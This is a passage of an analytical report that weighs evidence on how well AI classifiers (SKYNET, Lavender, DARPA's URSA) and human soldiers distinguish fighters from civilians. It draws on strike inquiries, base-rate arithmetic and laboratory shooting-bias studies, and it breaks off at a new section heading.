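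They tested the network on an imitation radar screen with five moving dots, one of which the user could steer towards a coast. The data contained 494 sets of positions. Because the dots are numbered arbitrarily, their method also trains the network on every possible ordering. Five dots have 120 orderings, so the 494 sets become 59,280. They kept a random 10% of the data for the test, and the network classified every dot correctly.

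If the researchers divided the data after making the reordered copies, as their description suggests, nearly every test case was a copy of a training case with the dots in a different order. The perfect score would then be weak evidence of how the system would handle new situations. The simulation also left out the hardest part of the problem, because the person steering the attacking dot knew that it was attacking, and no dot represented a fishing boat with an innocent reason to come close to the shore.

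The papers also describe no way for the system to learn from a false alarm, although it retrains itself after failing to warn of an attack. If a navy sank a fishing boat because of a high score, nothing in the described procedure would correct the score.

### Warning people and watching what they do

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to get better evidence by provoking a response. In 2018 it asked for proposals for a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). According to DARPA's *URSA*, the aim was to detect hostile forces in cities and positively identify them before American troops encountered them. People would still make the final decision about how to respond.

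Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes an example from DARPA. A sensor near a military base abroad detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone warns the person over a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building. Someone then comes out of another door, and the system confirms that it is the same person. A second drone sees the person heading for a restricted area again, sets off a flash-bang (a device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash) at a safe distance, and gives a sterner warning. A third flies in front of the person and shines a harmless laser dot on them. The person keeps walking at the same pace in the same direction, so the system alerts a human supervisor and summarises what has happened.

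In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, compared this to a checkpoint. A van approaches at 55 miles an hour, and soldiers have 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children. It would look the same from outside in either case, so the soldiers put up a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare or fire warning shots, and watch what the driver does each time. Root said that a driver who ignores several signals isn't necessarily a target, but that at some point the driver has "failed a number of tests".

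How much several failed tests prove depends on why people fail them. Suppose fighters ignore any one warning 60% of the time and civilians 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one ignored warning triples the odds that someone is a fighter. If people respond to each warning independently, three ignored warnings multiply the odds by 27. In the district where 2% of the men were fighters, a man who ignored all three would have about a 36% chance of being one.

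Now suppose the same 20% of civilians ignore each of the three warnings, perhaps because they don't understand the language, and about 22% of fighters also ignore all three. Ignoring all three warnings then leaves the odds that someone is a fighter almost unchanged, although a supervisor reading the summary might find it damning.

Root acknowledged that people might be deaf or might not hear a drone in a noisy street, and suggested trying another signal, such as a laser on the ground. That would help a deaf person, but not someone who understands the warning and is determined to fetch a child from school. He also said that innocent suspects under interrogation are often the angry ones, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone.

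The meaning of a response also depends on the message. In DARPA's example, the person runs into a building after the first warning, which could look like an attempt to hide. Root imagined a drone telling people to go to the nearest building, and a person who ran indoors then would be obeying it. A fighter who had heard about the tests could also obey.

Researchers would have to measure how often fighters and civilians respond in each of these ways. Root said they had little data on how people react to drones, because nobody had tried this before, and that he was "not convinced that it's going to work". He thought someone should try anyway, because surprise encounters between soldiers and civilians were already dangerous. He expected the system to make mistakes but to be better than nothing.

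Scharre advised the programme on ethics. In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), he drew much the same distinction as he did on the podcast six years later. He was comfortable with machines that present facts but less so with machines that make judgements, and he gave "is that person a combatant?" as a question that machines weren't very good at answering. A machine would be presenting a fact if it reported that a man kept walking after two warnings, but making a judgement if it labelled him hostile.

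URSA seems to have produced working equipment but no published measure of how well it distinguished hostile people from innocent ones. Kitware, a computer vision company, says its team was the only one of three to reach the second phase, with field tests planned until spring 2022. Kitware's task was to detect people in video, recognise them when they reappeared and classify their activities. Testers can check all of this by watching the video. Bennett (2023), a military police colonel, reports that senior officers saw a demonstration in April 2023 and were "highly impressed", but gives no figures. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes URSA in the past tense.

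A field test with actors would have provided correct labels, since the organisers would know whom they had told to act as fighters. But it would have measured how actors think fighters respond to a drone.

### Strikes on a pattern of behaviour

The United States has killed unidentified people because it believed that their behaviour fitted a pattern, or signature, associated with terrorist activity. American forces and the CIA carried out these "signature strikes" with drones in Pakistan and Yemen. As far as the public record shows, analysts rather than software compared people with the signatures, but a program could apply this sort of rule.

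Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, collected reported signatures in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013) and asked whether each would make an attack lawful under the law of armed conflict.

| Heller's assessment | Examples of signatures |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Planning attacks; handling explosives; being in an al-Qaeda training camp |
| Insufficient | Being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; travelling with armed men in trucks in an area under al-Qaeda's control |
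| Possibly sufficient, depending on further facts | Travelling in an armed group towards fighting; acting as a "facilitator" |

A drone could observe most of the signatures that Heller considers insufficient, such as a man's approximate age or a truck carrying people with rifles. The sufficient signatures describe conduct that makes someone a lawful target, but a camera doesn't show that conduct directly. It may show men lifting sacks into a truck, but someone still has to establish that the sacks contain explosives.

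Sceptics inside the American government made this objection at the time. In the New York Times' *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (2012), Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported complaints that the CIA's criteria were too lax. Men loading fertiliser, for instance, might be bomb-makers or farmers.

Becker and Shane also reported that, according to several officials, when the government counted the dead, it treated all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government assumed this about every such man near a target. If officials did count this way, the records would have made almost any signature look accurate, and a program trained on them would have learned to classify men near strikes as fighters.

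### How phone records become features

A mobile phone regularly contacts nearby masts, and the network records which mast it used and when. The network also records the handset, the SIM card, and the time and number of each call. These records are metadata, meaning they describe the calls but do not include what anyone said.

A program turns months of metadata into features, numbers that summarise how someone uses a phone. *SKYNET*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) presentation published by The Intercept, lists many of the features in the table below. This report adds the innocent explanations.

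| Feature | How a program can calculate it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Count the masts that the phone uses in a month | The owner drives a lorry |
| Little use, only incoming calls | Divide incoming calls by all calls | The owner can't afford to make calls |
| Frequent changes of SIM card or handset | Count the SIM cards in one handset | A family shares the phone |
| Frequent switching off | Count the gaps in the record | The electricity often fails |
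| Travelling companions | Look for phones that use the same masts at the same times | They are on the same bus |
| Common contacts | Compare the numbers that two phones call | The owners have the same relatives or doctor |

Another way to use contacts is to start from a suspect's phone and follow its calls. If every phone has 50 contacts and no two phones share any, two steps reach 2,500 phones and three reach 125,000. Real contacts overlap, so the true numbers are lower, but after a few steps most owners will have no connection with the suspect's activities.

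*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, shows how an army might use people's contacts to judge who is a fighter. The main character, Christo, is fictional, but Airwars says the technology is real. In the story, an army scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and classifies everyone who scores seven or more as a member. Christo scores seven, partly because 30% of his Facebook connections are members and he has called members six times in two weeks. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence.

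To judge the 30%, the analyst would need to know how many members other residents are connected to. If 30% of people Christo's age in the town serve in that army, his connections are average. The calls might be to a brother. Contacts are more useful for identifying fighters who keep apart from other people than those who live among relatives and neighbours.

### Seven phones and fifty-five million

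The best-documented attempt to find members of an armed group from phone records is SKYNET, an NSA project in Pakistan that looked for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda. The agency's slides from June 2012, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search through about 55 million "selectors". These are identifiers such as phone numbers, so the figure counts phones or SIM cards rather than individual people. In this experiment, the analysts looked for different people who used phones in similar ways instead of following calls from known suspects.

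They had seven known courier phones to learn from and calculated 80 features for each phone. Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. When the threshold was set to miss half of the couriers, the method wrongly flagged 20% of other phones.

The analysts then used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree sorts phones by a series of questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of masts. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the analysts trained the program on six couriers and had it look for the seventh among ordinary phones. They repeated this for each of the seven. They picked the 100,000 ordinary phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. When the program missed half of the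 couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the ordinary phones.

That 0.18% of 55 million phones comes to 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also calculated. The analysts later added more training examples and reported a rate of 0.008%, or 4,400 phones. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if there were 1,000, the results would be as follows.

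| False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Courier phones found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% |

If there were only 100 couriers, about 1% of the flags would be right even at the lower rate.

These totals show what would happen if the NSA applied the test threshold to every phone. The slides don't list 99,000 suspects. When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million phones, they examined the 500 with the highest scores.

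The miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from only seven phones. If a program finds four out of seven, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 90%. The seven couriers may also have resembled each other more than they resembled couriers the NSA had never noticed.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said in Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* that the agency's estimate of accuracy was "ridiculously optimistic" if it had used the same records for training and testing. The slides show that the analysts held back each courier in turn from training, which partly addresses his criticism. But the slides don't make clear whether the ordinary phones in the test were also left out of training. If they weren't, the true false positive rate could be much higher than 0.18%.

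The extra training examples behind the lower rate are another reason for doubt. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A phone could therefore count as a courier's because a report mentioned it and analysts found its travel interesting, and the program then learned to associate couriers with those same travel patterns. The error table, which is easier to read in ACLU's *SKYNET*, a copy of the same slides, also shows a slightly worse result on another measure, how near the top of the ranking the couriers came.

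### A journalist at the top of the list

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and often travelled to conflict areas to report. The NSA's slide listed Al Jazeera as his employer.

The program was probably right that Zaidan's phone moved like a courier's, because a journalist who interviews members of armed groups has to travel to where they are and arrange meetings with them. More accurate location records would have made the resemblance clearer. To distinguish him from a courier, the program would have needed information about why he travelled.

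The analysts also checked the 500 highest-scoring phones against the phones that the NSA was already monitoring. They found 21 matches, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance, and concluded that they were on the right track. The expected number implies that the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million phones, and it can't have believed that all of them belonged to couriers. The matches show that the program tended to pick phones whose owners the NSA already suspected of something, but not that the suspicions were correct. The slides also don't establish who owned most of the other 479 phones.

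People disagree about what happened to the results. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* raises the possibility that they led to drone strikes. Mic says that outsiders don't know whether a person reviewed the results or whether they went directly into targeting. The courier slides mention no strikes and describe the findings as preliminary, with much work remaining, which fits a project for generating leads.

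Zaidan sued the American government because he believed his place on the SKYNET list had put him on a "kill list". According to midpage's summary, *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the court found this inference too speculative. The court was ruling on whether his claims were plausible enough for the case to continue, so it didn't establish what the NSA did with the list. The public evidence doesn't show whether a SKYNET score led to any particular death.

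### Lavender in Gaza

Reporters described a much closer link between scores and strikes in Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said a program called Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected members.

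According to Abraham's sources, the program learned the characteristics of known members and looked for the same characteristics in other people. These included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. In a war, many civilians change address because they have fled, and phones pass from one person to another. The sources said the program sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

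The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand, found that about 90% were connected to Hamas, and then allowed general use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. That is long enough to listen to a voice recording, but not to work out why a program gave someone a high score. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

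Lavender's 10% error rate and SKYNET's 0.18% measure different things. Lavender's figure is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, while SKYNET's is the share of innocent phones that the program flagged. If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700 people in a population of about 2.2 million, a false positive rate of about 0.17%. The two programs may therefore have wrongly flagged innocent people at almost the same rate. The share of correct flags could still be much higher in Gaza because tens of thousands of people there belonged to the armed groups, while al-Qaeda's couriers were probably a tiny fraction of Pakistan's phone users.

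Being connected to Hamas also doesn't make someone a lawful target. Hamas governed Gaza, so it employed police, clerks and rescue workers, and their jobs alone don't give them a continuous combat function. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. A program trained on that data would treat a rescue worker as a correct match. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, fewer than 90% of the marked people were lawful targets.

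The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal conditions.

A week later, the Guardian published details of a video that makes the first part of this denial hard to accept. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and found others. He said that the military had used it in Gaza in 2021, and that people made the final decisions. In a September 2024 briefing, Human Rights Watch said the method was probably "positive unlabelled learning". Such a program learns from some known members and a large group of people whose status is unknown,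 which is roughly the data the NSA had.

The talk supports Abraham's description of the technology. It took place before the war, so it can't confirm how quickly officers approved strikes or how many people the program marked. Those claims depend on his sources' testimony.

### Learning from earlier suspicions

SKYNET's extra couriers and Lavender's known militants were people intelligence officers already suspected, so the programs learned the officers' mistakes too. A test against the same labels would count those mistakes as correct answers. If the officers had wrongly labelled every man who delivered money to a certain village as a courier, the test would mark a program correct for flagging them all.

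Another problem is that both methods treat most people whom officers never suspected as ordinary civilians during training. A fighter who avoids phones, or whose habits differ from those of known members, is therefore either absent from the data or mislabelled. Adding more phone records doesn't correct this, because the missing information is about the phones' owners.

Investigating a strike could in principle show whether a program was right, but the strike often destroys the evidence. The attackers may be unable to reach the site, and the people killed can't explain whom they were calling. If the army records a dead man as a militant because the program marked him, and developers then use that record as training data, the program will rate people like him as more likely to be militants, even though nobody has established whether he was one.

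Arrests provide better answers. An army that captures someone can question him, search his house, and compare his account with documents from the armed group. But this works only for people soldiers can capture, and interrogators can be wrong. Surveillance can help too. The NSA could have picked 100 phones at random from its top 500, regardless of which ones it was already monitoring, along with 100 low-scoring phones for comparison, and had analysts who didn't know the scores investigate the owners. Investigating a few hundred people would have taken months, but the agency could then have estimated how often a high score meant a courier.

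## How well do people judge who is a fighter?

Both defenders and critics of software for identifying fighters compare it with human soldiers. Official inquiries into mistaken strikes show in detail how soldiers and analysts reach their judgements and how those judgements go wrong. They do not show how often this happens, because inquiries mostly follow known failures.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

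Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and its Afghan partners were waiting for first light to search the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were driving through the area. The US military watched them for more than four hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The crew of a Predator drone followed them from Nevada, while image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video. The screeners could communicate with the crew only by text message, and the crew decided what to tell the air controller, who was on the ground with the team's commander.

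The geographer Derek Gregory used the records of the official inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, to reconstruct the morning in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations. His account lets readers separate mistakes about objects from mistakes about people.

The crew first looked for rifles in infrared video. When the sensor operator noticed that the men all had a cold spot on the chest, the pilot said that people there hid weapons by wrapping them in their clothes. At 5:34 both of them thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners reported a possible weapon. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot told the controller about a "possible rifle" and "two possible children", although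 the screeners had reported the children without the word "possible", according to the messages an intelligence sergeant later read to the inquiry.

The crew also explained away missing evidence. When passengers got out without rifles, the crew supposed the rifles were still in the vehicles. The sensor operator decided that a spot on the infrared image of a truck was "all their guns". The screeners counted 21 men of military age and no women, although there were women in the vehicles.

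Much of the case against the passengers rested on their behaviour rather than on objects. When they stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban did. A child helped to load a car, which the pilot took as a sign of guilt. Two people seemed to be wrestling in the back of a truck, so he reported the "potential use of human shields". The Afghan soldiers at Khod, who knew the area, told the Americans that nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, and that the vehicles must be bringing reinforcements.

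Then two fighter jets flew overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be circling round to attack from the side. The crew thought the vehicles might be doing that, and never passed the screeners' view to the controller. McHale's team later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he answered "travelled north". If soldiers count driving towards them and turning aside as equally hostile, a turn has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not make them any surer, but in Uruzgan they became surer.

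The Americans disagreed even about how far away the vehicles were. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit. A colonel who pressed for a strike believed they were getting closer, but he hadn't looked at a map. The ground commander thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated three hours. At a headquarters in Kandahar, a sergeant measured the distance as 12.8 kilometres. To cover that in 20 minutes, the vehicles would have had to average 38 kilometres an hour in a straight line, on tracks where they had rarely exceeded 16.

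Captain Brad Cowan, the military lawyer at that headquarters, watched the same video and saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He said that everybody in the country had a weapon, so AK-47s did not show hostile intent. Because the video was so poor, he also reasoned that anyone who looked like a child on it must be quite young. He advised a show of force instead of an attack, and his commander agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. Cowan later gave the inquiry confused answers about whether the vehicles were an imminent threat.

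The ground commander did not know about this plan and ordered two other helicopters to attack. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that the strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present.

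McHale blamed the Predator crew for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that it was harmless. So people with much the same evidence reached opposite conclusions. A machine that outperformed the Predator crew might still do worse than Cowan, so anyone who claims that machines judge better than people should specify which people.

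### A lens, a child and containers of water

On 12 July 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter over Baghdad saw a group of men, some of them armed. One of the men, the Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen, crouched at a corner and pointed a long camera around it. The crew mistook the camera for a rocket launcher and fired the helicopter's cannon, killing him and several others and wounding his colleague Saeed Chmagh.

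The army's investigators later found a real rocket launcher and Kalashnikov-type rifles near the bodies, so the crew had been right that the group had weapons but wrong about the two journalists. A van then stopped to pick up Chmagh, and the crew asked for permission to fire on it. This time they had no object to mistake for a weapon, and they inferred from the rescue itself that the rescuers belonged to the enemy. The attack killed Chmagh and wounded two children in the van.

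*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), by the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan, describes a strike in Ramadi, Iraq. In November 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building that they regarded as an Islamic State fighting position, and they struck it. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. The forces attacked without knowing what the object was, because of what they believed about the man and the building.

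On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and many Afghans, analysts used a drone to follow a white Toyota Corolla in the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The analysts saw men loading containers into the car and concluded that the containers held explosives, but reporters later found that Ahmadi had been taking water home. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

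Mahshie (2021) reported in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* that the military attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The watchers were expecting an attack in a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, so each ordinary stop and delivery looked like preparation for it.

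| Strike | Mistake about an object | Mistake about status or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Baghdad, 2007 | A camera taken for a rocket launcher | Journalists and rescuers taken for fighters |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Spots on an infrared image taken for guns; women overlooked | Prayer and a change of direction taken for signs of an attack |
| Ramadi, 2015 | A child taken for a heavy object | Unclear, since the man may have been a fighter |
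| Kabul, 2021 | Water taken for explosives | An aid worker taken for a bomber |

Better recognition of objects could have saved the child in Ramadi and might have saved the photographer in Baghdad. In Kabul, the watchers could already see the containers, and a sharper image would not have shown what was inside them. In Uruzgan, a perfect detector would have reported women and children, which might have stopped the strike. But it would not have corrected how the crew interpreted the prayer or the turn.

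### How often misidentification kills civilians

Larry Lewis has studied civilian casualties for the US military for many years as an analyst at CNA, an American research organisation. He distinguishes two ways an attack can kill civilians by mistake, according to CNA's *Larry Lewis*, a page of his comments to the press. One is collateral damage, where the target is valid but civilians are nearby, and the other is misidentification, where the attackers wrongly believe the target is valid.

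*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, attributes nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification. This can only refer to casualties that American and allied forces caused, because insurgents caused most of the total. Even for the allied forces, reliable numbers existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the conflict, according to a 2013 paper Lewis wrote for the US Department of Defense.

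Khan reported lower shares for misidentification in the air war against Islamic State. She sued the Pentagon to obtain its assessments of reported civilian casualties. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a legal article she co-wrote, describes more than 1,300 of these assessments, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. In the New York Times, she reported that the military listed misidentification as a cause in only 4% of cases in its documents. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

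The reporters did not choose those sites at random, so 17% may not hold for the whole campaign. But a weakness in the military's records could explain the difference between the two figures, since an analyst who mistook a family for fighters may make the same mistake when he watches the video again. The newspaper's figures also imply that misidentifications harmed, on average, about two and a half times as many civilians as other incidents did, probably because the attackers aimed at the civilians instead of hitting them by accident.

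None of these figures shows how often people misjudge who is a fighter. Suppose soldiers assess 10,000 civilians and wrongly attack 20 of them, while stray fragments from other strikes hit another 20. Misidentification accounts for half of the casualties. If the soldiers wrongly attack 200 and fragments hit 200, it still accounts for half, although the soldiers misjudge civilians ten times as often. As with the people digging beside roads, calculating the error rate requires knowing how many civilians the soldiers correctly left alone, and no army seems to have published that number.

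The number of prosecutions also does not show how well people judge who is a fighter. *“Mistakes” in War* summarises an argument by the lawyer Marko Milanovic that an honest and reasonable mistake does not seem to break the law of armed conflict. Its authors know of no case in which the United States has held a service member criminally responsible for such a mistake in its counterterrorism campaigns. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the Uruzgan strike to criticise the assumption that civilian harm is acceptable whenever an attack complies with the law.

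Watching for longer does not guarantee a better judgement. Common Dreams (2013) reported Lewis's finding that a drone strike in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a manned aircraft. The comparison cannot show that drones caused the difference, because their crews may have attacked different kinds of target. But it does not support the hope that keeping a camera overhead for hours will prevent most mistakes.

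Soldiers on the ground also misread intent, as in the cases of suspected bomb planters in the 2010 US Department of Defense study. In the first half of that year, allied forces in Afghanistan caused more civilian casualties through "escalation of force" than in any other way. In these incidents, soldiers warn people, for example at checkpoints, and then shoot at those who don't comply. In Iraq, such incidents killed or wounded more than 500 civilians in the first half of 2005.

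Local knowledge seems to help, though it doesn't prevent every serious mistake. The 2010 study found lower rates of civilian casualties when allied troops operated with Afghan forces, and the troops said their partners noticed cultural cues that helped identify real threats. But the Afghan soldiers at Khod had such knowledge and still misread the headlights.

Armies can also be slow to learn. Between 2006 and 2009, the US military investigated one incident after another in Afghanistan, changed its guidance and promised to prevent more, but the incidents continued. According to Lewis, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, the cycle ended only when commanders approved an outside study of many cases together.

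### Guns and tools in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers know what the object is and can count every mistake. Keith Payne (2001), in *Prejudice and Perception*, showed people a black or a white face for a fifth of a second, then a picture of a handgun or a hand tool, and asked which object they had seen. Without a deadline, people made few mistakes but recognised guns faster after a black face. When they had to answer within half a second, they made many more mistakes and mistook tools for guns more often after a black face than after a white one.

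Guns followed black and white faces equally often, so the faces did not help predict whether a gun would appear. An expectation about the person therefore made people worse at recognising the object.

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a simple video game in which black and white men appeared in ordinary settings, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. Players pressed one button to shoot and another not to. When they had 630 milliseconds to respond, they shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men, and more often failed to shoot armed white men than armed black men.

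Later results were mixed. In 2007 Correll and other colleagues compared police officers with members of the public. The officers also responded more slowly when a target did not fit the stereotype, but the target's race had little effect on their mistakes, which suggests that training or experience can help. Mekawi and Bresin (2015) combined 42 studies and found that race had small average effects on speed and on how readily people chose to shoot. They found no clear difference overall in how often people shot unarmed black and white targets.

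The closest experiment to the military problem is *Decisions to Shoot in a Weapon Identification Task* (2010), in which Fleming, Bandy and Kimble tested 37 male cadets at an American military university. The cadets had to shoot when a gun appeared briefly on a screen and hold fire when a tool appeared. After seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing, they recognised guns faster and more accurately but also shot at more tools. Cadets whose pupils widened most, a sign of arousal, made more of these mistakes.

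Another experiment suggests that carrying a weapon can have a similar effect. Trabucco and Heller describe research in which people who held a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. They overstate the results by calling them "unequivocal", because when Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld (2020) repeated the experiment with more participants, they again found an effect on speed and accuracy, but not on the measure of bias that the original researchers had reported.

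These studies show that people do not always answer the two questions in Scharre's example in order. They may judge the person first, which then affects whether they see a rifle or a rake. The Predator crew's search for rifles looks like a slow version of this, although nobody can test that by repeating the search with a different expectation. A classifier that receives only a cropped image of the hands cannot be biased by the person's clothing, but it also cannot use helpful information about the person, and it may have learned other biases from its training images.

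These experiments cannot be used to estimate the error rate of drone crews. The participants had less than a second to answer, saw clear pictures and faced no danger, while the people watching in Uruzgan and Kabul had hours to look but poor images. Guns and harmless objects also appeared about equally often in the experiments, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

### Would a machine without fear do better?

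The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the law of armed conflict better than soldiers, whose record he calls "dismal". Trabucco and Heller list six reasons he gives:

- A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and gather information at the risk of its own destruction.
- Its sensors will become far better than human eyes.
- It does not suffer from hatred, fear, hunger, exhaustion or stress.
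- It is free of "scenario fulfilment", the human habit of disregarding information that contradicts an expectation.
- It can combine information from more sources, and faster.
- It can report violations by the soldiers it works with.

Fear for one's own life can't explain Uruzgan, because the Predator crew was in Nevada. The pilot was afraid for the troops on the ground. He told the inquiry that treating the vehicles as a possible attack was "the most conservative call" because it protected them. One of McHale's officers had always taken "conservative" to mean holding fire. A machine would not remove this disagreement, because someone has to set its threshold. If a commander who worries mainly about missing an attack sets it low, the machine will mistake more civilians for fighters, even though it feels no fear.

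Scenario fulfilment describes the Predator crew well. A program could give a message such as "too far away to be flanking" the same weight at seven in the morning as at five, however long it had followed the vehicles. But a program trained on old strike records would repeat the mistakes of earlier crews.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, gives three reasons, which Trabucco and Heller also summarise, to doubt that machines can distinguish civilians from combatants. He says machines lack adequate vision and may be able to recognise a human but not much else. He says the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. And he thinks the awareness and common sense needed to make the distinction are probably beyond what computers can calculate.

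His objection about vision is weaker now that detectors can recognise some weapons and poses. The lack of a definition is still a problem, but for soldiers too. They learn from examples and rules of thumb, and a machine could also learn from examples if somebody could label them correctly. His claim about common sense is a prediction about technology, made before today's language models existed.

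In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, who also assessed the reported signatures for drone strikes, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions under control. He says that no such soldier exists, and that the relevant standard is how real soldiers behave.

One of Heller's examples is false surrender. Critics say that a machine could not distinguish a soldier who wants to surrender from one who is pretending. Heller replies that people can't do this reliably either. A soldier who pretends to surrender has to put down his weapon and expose himself to fire, so the trick would have died out long ago if it didn't work on people. He adds that a machine could recognise someone reaching for a weapon and, having no life to protect, could wait longer before it fired.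 He admits that civilians who take part in hostilities are a harder problem.

Heller is right that a machine's flaws do not show that people do better, but his own case has the same limit, because people's failures do not show that a machine would do better. To support his view that machines recognise objects about as well as people do, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Product photographs have known labels and good lighting. The system's accuracy is evidence of how well a machine could recognise a uniform, but little evidence of how well it could judge whether the man in the alleyway is guarding his house.

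Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared how well people and machines follow the law. They propose breaking each legal rule into tasks and measuring both on each task. In one example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. To avoid attacking them, a soldier or machine must recognise their clothes as civilian, see that they wear no distinctive sign and are cutting grass rather than digging trenches, and recognise the sickles as sickles. They suggest that a machine might eventually do better, because heat, noise, lack of sleep and the expectation of an enemy all make soldiers more likely to make mistakes in these tasks.

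This example favours the machine because three of the four tasks concern visible objects and the fourth concerns a visible activity, cutting grass. An observer who sees all of this correctly can tell the women's status. If the women were villagers with rifles, an observer could complete all four tasks and still not know whether they were fighters.

Soldiers make mistakes even when they only need to recognise an object. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, and that American forces lost 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles, 27 of them to their own fire. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. A former F/A-18 pilot, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), cites that operation as an example of human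 error but judges that people were still better at identifying targets than the algorithms of the time. The pilot also argues that armed forces would be obliged to use machines if machines ever proved superior in changing conditions.

### An officer who got it wrong

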